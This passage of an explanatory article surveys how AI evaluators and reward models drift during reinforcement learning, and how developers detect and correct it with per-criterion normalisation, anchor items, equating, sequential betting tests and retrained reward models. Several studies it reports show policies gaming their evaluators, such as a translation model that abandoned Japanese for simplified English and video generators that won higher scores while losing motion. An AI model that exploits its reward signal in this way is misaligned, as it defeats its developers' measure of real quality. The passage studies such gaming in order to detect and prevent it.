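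Subtracting the group mean removes any information about how good the group was overall. Training therefore encourages the response that scored 4 in a group with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and discourages the response that scored 7 in a group with scores of 7, 8, 9 and 10. As explained earlier, this usually does no harm.

Subtracting the group's mean reward can cause problems when the group's overall reward level is part of the goal. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), Gao, Shi and colleagues study rewards that encourage variety. If two answers to a prompt differ, both receive the same bonus, so subtracting the mean removes it, just as it would remove a shift in the evaluator's scale. They trained a model to match the spread of human opinion on survey questions, with two answers per question. Subtracting the group mean made the model converge on the majority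 answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their method, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to 0.08.

### Normalising each criterion separately

When a reward sums several criteria, the criterion with the largest standard deviation dominates GRPO's advantages. Ichihara and colleagues prove that, in large groups with uncorrelated criteria, each criterion's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two criteria have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1, and their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98.

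MO-GRPO normalises each criterion within the group and then adds the results. For answer $g$ with scores $R_{1,g}$ to $R_{K,g}$ on $K$ criteria:

$$A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_{i,g} - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

The mean and standard deviation of $R_i$ are computed over the answers in the group. If the $K$ criteria are uncorrelated, each now has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or about 0.71 for two criteria.

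The paper's two propositions are that shifting and stretching each criterion by its own amounts can change the order of two answers under GRPO but not under MO-GRPO. MO-GRPO's advantages don't change at all, because every term in its sum stays the same.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability rewards varied more, and GRPO improved readability at the expense of accuracy. One model trained with GRPO stopped writing Japanese because simplified English earned a readability score of 0.99. When that model was trained with GRPO, GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% when it was trained with MO-GRPO.

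In a similar test on Chinese, 69% of the translations after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 6% after MO-GRPO. When the team added a penalty for using the wrong language, the share after GRPO fell to 1%, and GRPO's win rate against the untrained model came within 3 points of MO-GRPO's. Much of the damage therefore came from the readability reward's failure to penalize the wrong language, which a developer could fix directly.

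In another experiment, the researchers normalised each criterion with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured beforehand on older translation data. This prevented the problem almost as well as MO-GRPO did. They conclude that the scales need to be reasonably balanced, but not necessarily by normalising within each group. However, fixed statistics only suit a scale that doesn't change, and the researchers found that other translation data had different statistics, which made learning unstable.

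The invariance can discard useful information. In the earlier example, answer A scored 7 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, and answer B scored 4 and 5. If these two answers form a group, A's helpfulness score is one standard deviation above the mean and its safety score is one below. B's are the reverse, so both answers get an advantage of zero. As Gao and colleagues note, dividing by the standard deviation in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference, so MO-GRPO can't use the fact that A leads by 3 points on helpfulness and trails by 2 on safety. Doubling the safety scores no longer reverses the order, but only because the two answers are already tied.

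A third answer brings back some information about the gaps, but the result then depends on what the third answer is:

| Third answer (helpfulness, safety) | A's advantage | B's advantage | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 6, 1 | 1.07 | −0.11 | A |
| 1, 3 | 0.52 | 1.41 | B |

The third answer affects how large the gap between A and B is on each criterion after rescaling. If it scores 1 for helpfulness, it widens the spread of helpfulness scores, so A's 3-point lead is smaller relative to that spread. A single answer has less effect in a larger group.

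Training can also make almost no progress when its criteria conflict. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised a Llama model's average score from the reward model from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both goals matter, but a developer who cares more about one of them would want a different result.

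Ichihara and colleagues suggest an extension that would allow that by giving each normalised criterion its own weight. If helpfulness had a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4, A would get an advantage of 0.2 and B −0.2. But weights don't solve the problem of trivial differences. If all the answers in a group are equally safe, noise in the judge's safety scores still gets that criterion's full weight.

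## Telling a changed evaluator from a changed model

Rescaling adjusts for a change in scores but doesn't show whether the policy or the evaluator caused it. Developers can find out by rescoring a fixed set of answers.

### Anchor items

An anchor item is a fixed answer with a fixed, trusted label, usually a human score. The developer collects the anchors before training starts and has the current evaluator rescore them periodically. The policy can't affect these answers, so if their scores change by more than the evaluator's usual noise, the evaluator must have changed, whether through a new model, a new prompt or different settings.

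Suppose the average training score rises from 6 to 7 while the average score of the anchors, which stay fixed, rises from 5 to 5.6. If the drift raised every score by the same amount, the evaluator accounts for 0.6 points of the rise in the training score and better answers account for the other 0.4.

Rescoring the anchors is enough to show that the evaluator changed, and comparing its scores with the human labels shows whether it became more accurate. If people gave the anchors 5.5 on average and the evaluator's average rose from 5.0 to 5.6, its scores went from 0.5 points too low to 0.1 too high.

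The number of anchors limits how small a change a developer can detect. Sunkavalli tested a monitor that compares two versions of a judge on the same 20 essays. For four of the five version changes tested, it had at least an 86% chance of detecting the change. The fifth, a shift of 19 points on the 1000-point scale, needed about 100 essays because a new version doesn't change every score by the same amount. If the changes to individual scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11, so a 19-point shift could be due to chance. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5.

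### Converting new scores to the old scale

Testing bodies have a similar problem when two groups of students take different versions of an exam. If the second group scores higher, its students may be more able or its version may have been easier. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to statistical software for exam scores, explains the standard solution, which is to also give both groups an anchor test as a common measure of ability.

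Anchors also allow a conversion between the two scales. In linear equating, as the National Academies in the United States define it, testers adjust the scores on one test so that their mean and standard deviation match those of the other. The testing company Pearson's *Formula for Equating* does this by setting the standardised scores equal. Applied to an evaluator, with the means $m$ and standard deviations $s$ taken from the anchors, the formula is

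$$\frac{x - m_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{new}}} = \frac{y - m_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{old}}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = m_{\text{old}} + \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\,(x - m_{\text{new}})$$

Here $x$ is a score from the new evaluator and $y$ is its equivalent on the old scale. Suppose the anchors' scores had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 under the old evaluator, and have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1 under the new one. A score of $x = 8$ is one standard deviation above the new mean, so $y = 5 + 2 = 7$.

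The standard deviations include the evaluator's noise, which can make the formula's correction wrong. If the true spread stays at 2 but the new evaluator adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, the anchors' standard deviation becomes 2.5. The formula then corrects for a stretch that didn't happen, shrinking real differences to 80% of their proper size. Averaging several scores for each anchor reduces this error.

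Sunkavalli also tested such conversions, using essays with human scores to put each judge on the human scale. Without correction, the judges' typical error on other essays was 191 points. Subtracting the average offset, estimated from 100 essays, reduced it to 160, and linear equating reduced it to 154, though the difference between these two methods could be due to chance. Equipercentile equating, which matches the two distributions percentile by percentile, overfitted the 100 essays and reduced the error only to 178. Most of the error remained under every method, because changing a judge's scale does not remove the differences between its scores and human scores on particular essays.

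The conversion did fix comparisons of averages. Calibrating each version separately on 100 essays cut the false 133-point decline mentioned earlier to 0.1 points on average, and the error was within 13 points in 95% of cases.

Zhang and Yang found more serious failures. They fitted a straight line from old scores to new ones on 24 anchors and required it to explain at least two thirds of the change in the average score of other proposals. The line failed this test for both Qwen and Gemma. One reason was the choice of anchors. The old Gemma judge had scored them all within two points of each other, which left the slope of the line almost undetermined.

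Anchors drawn at random from the main pool worked better for Qwen, where 40 were usually enough. For Gemma, 80 anchors still failed in 77% of draws. Even a line fitted to the whole pool of 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed. Some of that variation was judge noise, but a linked scale can have the right average while many individual scores remain wrong.

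Badly chosen anchors can also lead to a wrong estimate of the size of a shift. When Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3, the new judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the main pool. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. Anchors should therefore resemble the answers that the evaluator normally scores.

Because a conversion can't repair every kind of drift, Zhang and Yang propose checking for the worst kinds first:

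1. If more than half the anchors get the same score, or the judge barely separates sound anchors from flawed ones, don't use the new judge.
2. If the order of the anchors has changed more than it does when one version scores them twice, keep the old judge or rescore everything with the new one.
3. If only the level has moved, convert the scores.

The thresholds were set after some of the data had been seen, so they need testing on other data. On the main pool, switching between the models in each of the three pairs, even the Qwen pair, changed the order of the proposals by more than the second check allows. Three pairs are a small sample, but they suggest that replacing a judge's model seldom produces a pure shift.

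Anchors can become unreliable too. If an exam question leaks, students answer it correctly more often without knowing more. Testers commonly guard against this by comparing the anchor questions with one another. If nine of them became harder or easier by similar amounts and the tenth changed far more, they drop the tenth and recalculate the link. This check finds a few unreliable anchors but not a change that affects most of them.

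An anchor answer's label can become outdated even though its text is fixed, for instance when people's standards change. Li therefore recommends relabelling anchors periodically. Anchors also stop being an independent check if developers train the evaluator on them.

### A test that developers can read at any time

Developers would like to check the anchors continuously, but repeated checking causes false alarms. A standard significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so after 14 independent checks at least one false alarm is more likely than not. Li avoids this with a method that uses two monitors, designed for companies that use an AI judge to monitor a deployed product.

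The first monitor tracks the quality of the product's answers. A cheap judge scores every answer, and in Li's main set-up a stronger judge also scores a random 30% of them. The monitor combines the two sets of scores and raises an alarm if quality for any combination of criterion and topic seems to have fallen more than 0.05 below its usual level, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The second monitor tracks the strong judge. After every five product answers, the judge rescores one of 200 anchors, picked at random. The monitor records the gap between this score and the human label and compares it with the average gap at the start.

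Both monitors use a betting test. For the anchors, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and keeps betting that the judge has become more lenient. Let $g$ be the gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $g_0$ its average at the start. Each anchor multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1 + \lambda\,(g - g_0)$$

The gambler chooses the stake $\lambda$ before the judge scores the anchor, and a cap on $\lambda$ keeps the gambler's money from falling below zero. If the judge hasn't changed, $g$ averages $g_0$, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bet is fair. Ville's inequality (1939) implies that a gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of *ever* turning £1 into £100. This bound holds for any number of bets, so the developer can check the total after each one without raising the chance of a false alarm.

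A second gambler bets that the judge has become harsher. With five criteria there are ten gamblers, and the monitor raises an alarm when any of them reaches £100. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%.

If the judge becomes 0.2 more lenient, $g$ rises by 0.1, because the rescaling halves the change. With a stake of 1 and no noise, the first gambler's money grows by 10% per anchor and passes £100 after 49 anchors, or 245 product answers. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, so detection takes longer.

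### The guard window and the three verdicts

A harsher judge makes the product look worse, so it can set off both monitors. Li's rule turns the alarms into one of three verdicts:

- "None" means that neither monitor has raised an alarm.
- "Judge" means that the anchor monitor has raised one, either before the product monitor or within a set number of answers after it.
- "System" means that the product monitor has raised one and the anchor monitor has not done so in time.

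The guard window is a set number of answers. Suppose the product monitor raises an alarm at answer 800 and the anchor monitor raises one 150 answers later, at answer 950. The verdict is "judge" with a window of 300 and "system" with a window of 50.

A wider window delays the "system" verdict but allows more time to detect a change in the judge from the anchors. The chance of wrongly concluding that the judge changed stays at or below 10% however wide the window is, because a change in the product doesn't affect the anchors.

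### How well the method worked

For each experiment, Li drew 60 random streams of 1,200 answers from a set of about 1,500 and changed the judge after answer 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verdict was "judge" in all 60 streams, typically about 500 answers after the change. In a comparison with other tests, Li reports a detection rate of 97% for the same change. The rate is probably below 100% because two of the 60 alarms came before the change.

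According to Li, the usual industry practice is to run a significance test on a rolling window of recent anchors. This test raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting test.

Detection depended heavily on the number of anchor scores. When the monitor had 50 anchors and rescored one after every 20 answers, it detected the new version in only 4 of 60 streams. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the full set-up detected it in 50 of 60.

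The new version was more lenient, and the product monitor looks only for declines, so this change was unlikely to cause a wrong verdict. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it made the product look worse. In 120 streams with the stricter prompt and a guard window of 300 answers, the verdict was "judge" in 110 and "system" in 10. With a window of 50, it was "system" in 29. On the summaries, all 120 verdicts were correct with the wider window. Li's abstract gives this result as 240 out of 240, but the results table contains 120 streams.

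In half of these streams, the product had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict there, because the product scores are unreliable until someone recalibrates the judge. A developer who took "judge" to mean that the product was fine would miss a real decline. A verdict of "none" doesn't prove that the product is fine either. When only the product got worse, the method detected the change in 41 of 60 streams on the first dataset and 56 of 60 on the summaries.

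The streams all come from one version change and one prompt change. They show that the method works reliably on different samples of answers, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle other changes.

Li tested the method on simulated product monitoring, not on training runs. The anchor monitor should also work for training runs, because it doesn't use the product's answers. It needed about 100 anchor scores to detect the new version, so a run that rescored 20 anchors at every step might detect a similar change in five steps. The product monitor is less suitable, because it compares quality with a fixed level and a policy in training is meant to keep changing.

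### Measuring changes in order

The human labels in Li's anchor test stay the same throughout, so the average gap between them and the judge's scores changes only when the judge's average score does. If a new judge scored half the anchors 0.1 higher and the rest 0.1 lower, the average gap would not change.

The measure that Shan and Shao propose for semantic drift can detect such a change. For a fixed set of answers, it is

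$$\text{Drift}(t) = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

where $s_0$ are the scores at the start and $s_t$ the scores at time $t$. They suggest a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the answers. The table applies it to four anchors that scored 2, 4, 6 and 8 at the start.

| Later scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Drift measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 5, 7, 9, 11 | 8 | 2.24 | 0 |
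| 4, 8, 12, 16 | 10 | 4.47 | 0 |
| 4.7, 4.9, 5.1, 5.3 | 5 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.24 | 0.2 |

The measure is zero under any shift or stretch of the scores, so it cannot detect inflation. It also cannot detect compression that preserves the order of the scores, and it is undefined if every anchor gets the same score. In the last row, where two answers have swapped ranks, it is the only one of the three statistics that changes.

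Li's stricter prompt lowered the average score most on helpfulness, but the old and new helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90, so the drift measure would be only 0.10. The average barely moved on verbosity, where the correlation was 0.60 and the drift would be 0.40. A developer who tracked only the average would worry about helpfulness and miss the greater reordering of answers on verbosity.

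Noise raises the drift measure even when the judge stays the same. When Zhang and Yang had the same versions of the judge score the proposals twice, the rank correlation was mostly between 0.68 and 0.82, which would give a drift measure of 0.18 to 0.32 without any drift. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which tends to give lower values than the Spearman correlation that Shan and Shao mention. Because of this noise, Shan and Shao advise setting the alarm threshold relative to a correlation measured at the start.

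For group-normalised training, a single correlation over all the anchors can also be misleading. Suppose two answers to an algebra prompt score 2 and 3, and two answers to a cooking prompt score 6 and 7. If the evaluator later adds 6 points to every algebra answer, the algebra scores become 8 and 9. The rank correlation over all four answers falls to −0.6, a drift of 1.6, yet the better answer to each prompt still scores higher and the advantages don't change. Keeping several anchor answers for each prompt and calculating the correlation within each prompt would be more useful.

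### Showing the judge a scored example

A cheaper aid is to put an already scored answer in the judge's prompt as a reference point for its scale. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 questions with four answers each. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 and succeeded if the correct answer scored strictly highest. For each question, the researchers had the model score an answer to a different question once, then showed the judge this same scored example with all four answers.

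Adding a scored example raised accuracy from 71.7% to between 72.4% and 73.8%. Bad answers worked slightly better as examples than good ones, and an example from a different category of question worked as well as one from the same category. Averaging eight scores per answer raised accuracy to 81.5%, at about five times the cost. Part of that gain came from breaking ties, which counted as failures and fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. Combining averaging with a scored example made almost no further difference (81.7% at best).

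These experiments measured accuracy at one time, not whether a scored example keeps the scale steady when the judge changes. A developer could keep the old judge's score for the example, hoping to pull the new judge towards the old scale. However, any change to a judge's prompt can move its scores. When Zhang and Yang gave old and new judges identical facts about each proposal, irrelevant facts narrowed the gap between versions at least as much as relevant ones did. In training, the judge should also use the same example for every answer in a group, since different examples could put the answers on different scales.

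Kleinkop and colleagues used a search procedure to choose several examples from earlier answers that humans had scored. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the typical error stayed between 0.53 and 0.57 on a five-point scale, even after the typical human score changed abruptly. Overall, the error was 39% lower than with the original prompt. A smaller version of the search reduced a GPT judge's error by only 8%, so the benefit doesn't transfer reliably.

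### Answers unlike the anchors

Old anchors can't show that an unchanged evaluator misjudges new kinds of answer. The reward models in the over-optimisation experiments described earlier were frozen, so any anchor-based measure of drift would have stayed at zero while the answers got worse.

Detecting when an unchanged evaluator overrates the policy's current answers requires fresh trusted labels on those answers. Suppose the evaluator scores the anchors 0.2 points above their human labels both at the start and in week three, but scores the policy's week-three answers 1.5 points above fresh human labels. The evaluator hasn't changed, so the extra 1.3 points must come from the new answers, unless the labellers have become stricter. Mixing some old anchors into the labellers' queue would test for that.

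A modest number of human labels can reveal an error this large. If the difference between the evaluator's score and the human label has a standard deviation of 1 point, 20 labels give the average difference to within about 0.4 points, and 100 labels to within 0.2. The developer should choose the answers at random. Picking the highest-scoring ones would make even an unbiased evaluator seem to score too high, because some of them score highly only through noise.

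Kleinkop and colleagues used fresh labels to decide when to revise a judge's prompt. One version of their system started a revision whenever the average error over the latest 20 labelled answers reached 0.4. Its error over the whole stream of answers was 0.47 with one revision method and 0.49 with another, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 when revisions followed a fixed schedule. They assumed that every answer immediately received a human score, which few developers could afford.

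Developers can't tell from the average gap between scores and labels whether training is going wrong, because an error that is the same for every answer to a prompt cancels out when those answers are compared. A more useful check is to have people rank several current answers to the same prompt and see whether the evaluator ranks them in the same order.

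## Keeping the evaluator accurate as the model changes

If the evaluator ranks the policy's current answers differently from people, rescaling its scores won't help, because rescaling leaves the order unchanged. The most direct remedy is to collect human comparisons of the current answers and retrain the reward model on them. A long run may need this several times, and human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep an evaluator accurate with old labels, unlabelled answers or a small set of trusted examples.

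### Reweighting old comparisons

A reward model fitted to the starting model's answers can be wrong about later ones, even with unlimited data. Suppose a reward model can only fit a straight line relating an answer's length to its quality, while people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that. The starting model mostly writes 50 to 150 words, so the best line slopes upwards, however many comparisons of these answers the developer collects. Training on this reward lengthens the answers until most exceed 200 words, where the line should slope downwards.

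*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) calls such a reward model inconsistent, the statistical term for an estimate that doesn't approach the right value as data accumulate. The argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, so its best compromise depends on which answers are common. A model that could represent the preferences exactly would not have this problem, given enough varied data.

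Their remedy is to give each old comparison a weight that reflects how likely the current policy is to produce the two answers:

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y_+ \mid x)\;\pi_t(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model that wrote the answers, and $y_+$ and $y_-$ are the preferred and rejected answers. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 1.5. With these weights, the average loss on old comparisons equals the average loss on comparisons of the current policy's answers. The developer needs no new labels, because a person's preference between two texts doesn't depend on which model wrote them. In the length example, the few old comparisons of very long answers would gain enough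 weight to turn the slope negative.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no single comparison has a loss above $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted model's loss exceeds that of the best available model by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + WC\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the reward model can fit random noise. Both terms shrink as $N$ grows, but if $W$ doubles, the second term needs four times as many comparisons to stay the same.

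For language models, $W$ can be enormous. If training makes each token of two 50-token answers 10% more likely, each answer becomes 117 times as likely, and $W$ for the pair is nearly 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise $W$ to the power 0.001 in their language experiments, which turns 14,000 into about 1.01. Even $e^{100}$ would become only about 1.1, so the reward model trains on something close to the original, unweighted data.

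They tested the method with a large reward model in place of human labellers, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had done. A one-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts, and the large reward model compared its summaries with reference summaries. Over three runs, the average win rate was 62.9% with PPO and 73.6% when the team also retrained the reward model twice. On a chatbot task the gains were only about 3 or 4 points. These are the results of single runs that separate the method's parts:

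| Training on summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Changing the reference point of the KL penalty accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The remaining 4.2 points could be partly chance, since the win r2ate varied by 4.3 points with no trend when only the power changed. It was 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% for powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. A retrained reward model also has different accidental errors, so the policy can't keep exploiting the old ones. Retraining with every weight equal to 1 would show how much of the gain comes from this change in errors.

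The evidence for weighting is clearer in a small experiment where the policy chose points on a plane and the team didn't flatten the weights. Training with a reweighted reward model came close to the best policy in three rounds, while standard training stalled. But reweighting can't give a reward model information about a kind of answer that is missing from the old comparisons.

Labelling the new answers automatically would fill that gap if the labels are right. Ackermann and colleagues compared their method with one that retrains the reward model on synthetic labels for the policy's latest answers. The retraining method had a lower win rate than plain PPO in three of four tests, for example 72.8% against 80.5% for a Qwen model on summaries. They found no public code for the retraining method and wrote their own version, so the comparison may understate its performance.

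### Matching the new answers to the old ones

A reward model can also learn from new answers that are unlabelled. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes DIAL, a method that trains a language model with two outputs. The first is an ordinary reward, fitted to labelled comparisons from a source domain such as English. The second, the critic, learns to give high scores to source texts and low scores to unlabelled texts from a target domain such as Korean. The language model then adjusts its internal representation of the texts so that the critic can no longer tell the domains apart. The reward is therefore supposed to depend on features that the two domains share.

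The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the source points to reproduce the target distribution. Wu and Choudhury give the bound

$$\text{error on target} \;\le\; \text{error on source} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change from one text to a similar one. DIAL reduces both terms on the right.

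In tests with English labels, average accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese rose from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as with labels in those languages. A harder test used short arguments as the source and long student essays as the target. Rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.508 to 0.556, but two simpler methods did slightly better, and training on labelled essays gave 0.855.

All the tests used two fixed domains, but during training the quality of the answers changes as well as their style, which makes matching risky. Suppose 80% of the old answers are good, but the policy has learned to exploit a weakness in the evaluator and only 20% of the new ones are. If the two sets of representations match perfectly, at least 60% of the new answers must have the same representations as old answers of the opposite quality. The average score would also be the same for both sets, so it would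 not show the decline. DIAL seems better suited to a new language or writing style than to a policy that exploits its evaluator.

### Criteria written for the current answers

As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt may all satisfy general criteria such as clarity and so score about the same. The gain from moving probability between two answers equals the gap between their scores, so there is little to learn once the gaps vanish. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* tries to restore these gaps. One model, the generator, reads a group of the policy's current answers and writes yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5. A second, frozen model checks every answer against the same criteria, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it passes.

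The generator earns a reward when its criteria split the group. If a share $\bar v_m$ of the answers passes criterion $m$, which has weight $w_m$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, \bar v_m (1 - \bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

A criterion adds the most to the reward when half of the answers pass it, and nothing when all of them do. Suppose two of four answers explain that air scatters blue light more than red, and all four are polite. The explanation criterion then scores 0.25 and the politeness criterion scores 0. With weights of 5 for explanation and 1 for politeness, the reward is $(5 \times 0.25 + 1 \times 0)/6$, or about 0.21.

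This reward does not depend on which answers pass. Reversing every verdict changes $\bar v_m$ to $1 - \bar v_m$, which leaves the product $\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)$ the same. But an answer's score changes from $S$ to $1 - S$, so every gap changes sign. In the example, the two answers with the explanation drop from 1 to 0, while the others rise from 0.17 to 0.83. A policy trained on the reversed scores would learn to leave the explanation out. The generator could also get a high reward with a trivial criterion, such as whether an answer contains a list.

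To fix the direction, the researchers use prompts that come with seven answers already ranked from best to worst. The generator sees only the policy's answers to the prompt, but the frozen model also applies the resulting criteria to the ranked ones. If $S_i$ is the score of the answer ranked $i$-th, the generator receives

$$\sum_{i<j} \frac{\log \text{sigmoid}(S_i - S_j)}{(j-i)\,2^{\,i-1}}$$

which is higher when better answers score higher. The order of the top two answers has a weight of 1, and that of the bottom two only 1/32. Reversing every verdict would now lower the generator's reward. The training algorithm normalises this reward and the one for splitting separately before adding them, much as MO-GRPO does for separate criteria.

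Average accuracy over six preference benchmarks was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranked answers and 52.7% without the reward for splitting. The ranked answers may add little because a language model already tends to write criteria that describe good answers. Splitting also helps on these benchmarks because ties don't count as correct. The untrained generator scored 36.4% on a benchmark of paired answers, where guessing would give 50%, so many of its failures were probably ties.

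To test whether updating the evaluator helps, the researchers trained a generator on the original policy's answers and used it to train the policy. They then trained the generator further on either the updated policy's answers or the old ones. The updated policy's answers improved the generator more, while the old answers could make it worse. The updated policy improved on all four writing benchmarks when trained further with the updated generator, and it improved less with the old one.

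The second comparison is harder to interpret because the updated generator had also had more training. Comparing it with a generator trained for the same amount on old answers would separate the effect of fresh answers from that of extra training.

The criteria differ from group to group, so the same score can mean different things in different groups. Rewarding criteria for splitting the answers also favours those that half the answers pass, which pushes the average score towards 0.5 however good the answers become.

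### A score that stays level by design

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, show the same loss of meaning more directly in a video generator. The generator starts from noise and removes it step by step, and a reward model scores the unfinished video in compressed form. The team first trained the generator against a fixed reward model and compared the scores of 256 real and 256 generated videos:

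| Training step | Real videos | Generated videos | Gap | Generated videos with clear motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 0.115 | 68% |
| 500 | 0.554 | 0.753 | 0.199 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 0.241 | 28% |

The scores of the real videos, which act as anchors, hardly moved. The generated videos scored steadily higher even as they lost motion and some image quality, so the fixed reward model increasingly overrated them.

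CORE updates the reward model ten times for each update of the generator. The reward model learns to score a good real video above a generated one, and also above a poor real video. Without the second comparison, it could succeed just by recognising generated footage. With this method, the gap between the scores of real and generated videos stayed near zero, and both scored about 0.55 at the end.

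A gap of zero could mean that the generated videos have become as good as real ones, or that the reward model can't tell them apart. Su and colleagues say that their reward model separates the two only weakly, so the second explanation is at least partly right. A chess player who always faces opponents of equal strength has a similar problem, because she wins about half her games whether or not she improves. In both cases, measuring progress requires an outside standard.

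On VBench, a separate video benchmark, the total score rose from 83.96 to 84.92. The share of videos with clear motion rose to 87%, but image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4. The comparison with the fixed reward is unclear because the paper gives that method's image quality after 500 steps as 67.07 in one table and 60.01 in another.

Retraining the reward model was not enough to keep training stable. A simpler version trained the generator to reach a score of 0.9. The share of videos with motion rose to 90% at step 300, then fell to 19% by step 750 as the generator began to produce nearly still videos. Real videos score only about 0.55 on the retrained scale, so the generator never reached the target and the reward kept driving updates to it.

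Instead of using a fixed target score, CORE trains the generator to match the score of a real video for the same prompt. This part of the objective stops affecting training once the generated video reaches that score. Both scores come from the current reward model, so a shift in its scale cancels out. In a controlled comparison, 57% of generated videos had motion with the fixed target and 69% with the relative one.

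### Calibrating a judge and leaving it fixed

Freezing the evaluator keeps its scale steady if the scores remain accurate on new answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested this on maths problems with known answers, where quality is simply right or wrong. Their judge gives the probability $p$ that an answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. They adjust it with two constants:

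$$r = \text{sigmoid}\big(1.036\,\text{logit}(p) - 0.556\big)$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For example, a raw probability of 0.8 becomes about 0.71. They fitted the constants to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept them fixed while a small Qwen model trained for 100 steps.

Each step produced 256 answers, or 25,600 in all, and the team compared every reward with the answer key. They sorted the rewards into ten ranges and measured the gap between the average reward and the share of correct answers in each. The calibration error, which is the weighted average of these gaps, was 0.074 for the new judge and 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same language model and calibrated with the same labels. The new judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was little sign of drift.

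Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the new judge and to 75.5% with the ordinary one, but the 1.3-point gap between them could be chance. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%. One reason is that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so the slight differences in the judge's scores within those groups could not reflect which final answers were correct. Calibration also matters less for choosing between answers than for interpreting a score, because the two-constant adjustment never changes how the answers rank.

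The judge was less well calibrated on problems that the starting model usually failed. It gave answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The lower share of correct answers could explain this gap. In the labelled set, 36% of answers were correct, so the odds of a correct answer were 0.36/0.64, or 0.56. At 17%, the odds are 0.20. If the judge still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, multiplying its odds by 0.20/0.56, or 0.36, should correct its probabilities. This lowers a probability of 0.5 to 0.27. By the same reasoning, a frozen judge may give probabilities that are too low as a policy improves.

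Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, which would correct the scale without changing how the judge ranks answers. Their evidence comes from one run per reward, on maths alone, and they work for the company that built the judge. Open-ended tasks have no answer key for checking whether the probabilities are still right.

### How often to change the evaluator

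Updating an evaluator can correct its ranking of current answers but puts new scores on a different scale from old ones. How much this disrupts training depends on what the algorithm carries over from before the update. PPO carries over a value function, which Ackermann and colleagues reset every time they retrained the reward model. They got better results when they retrained after every 100,000 answers than after every 25,000 or 50,000. They suspect that frequent changes left the value function too little time to become accurate.

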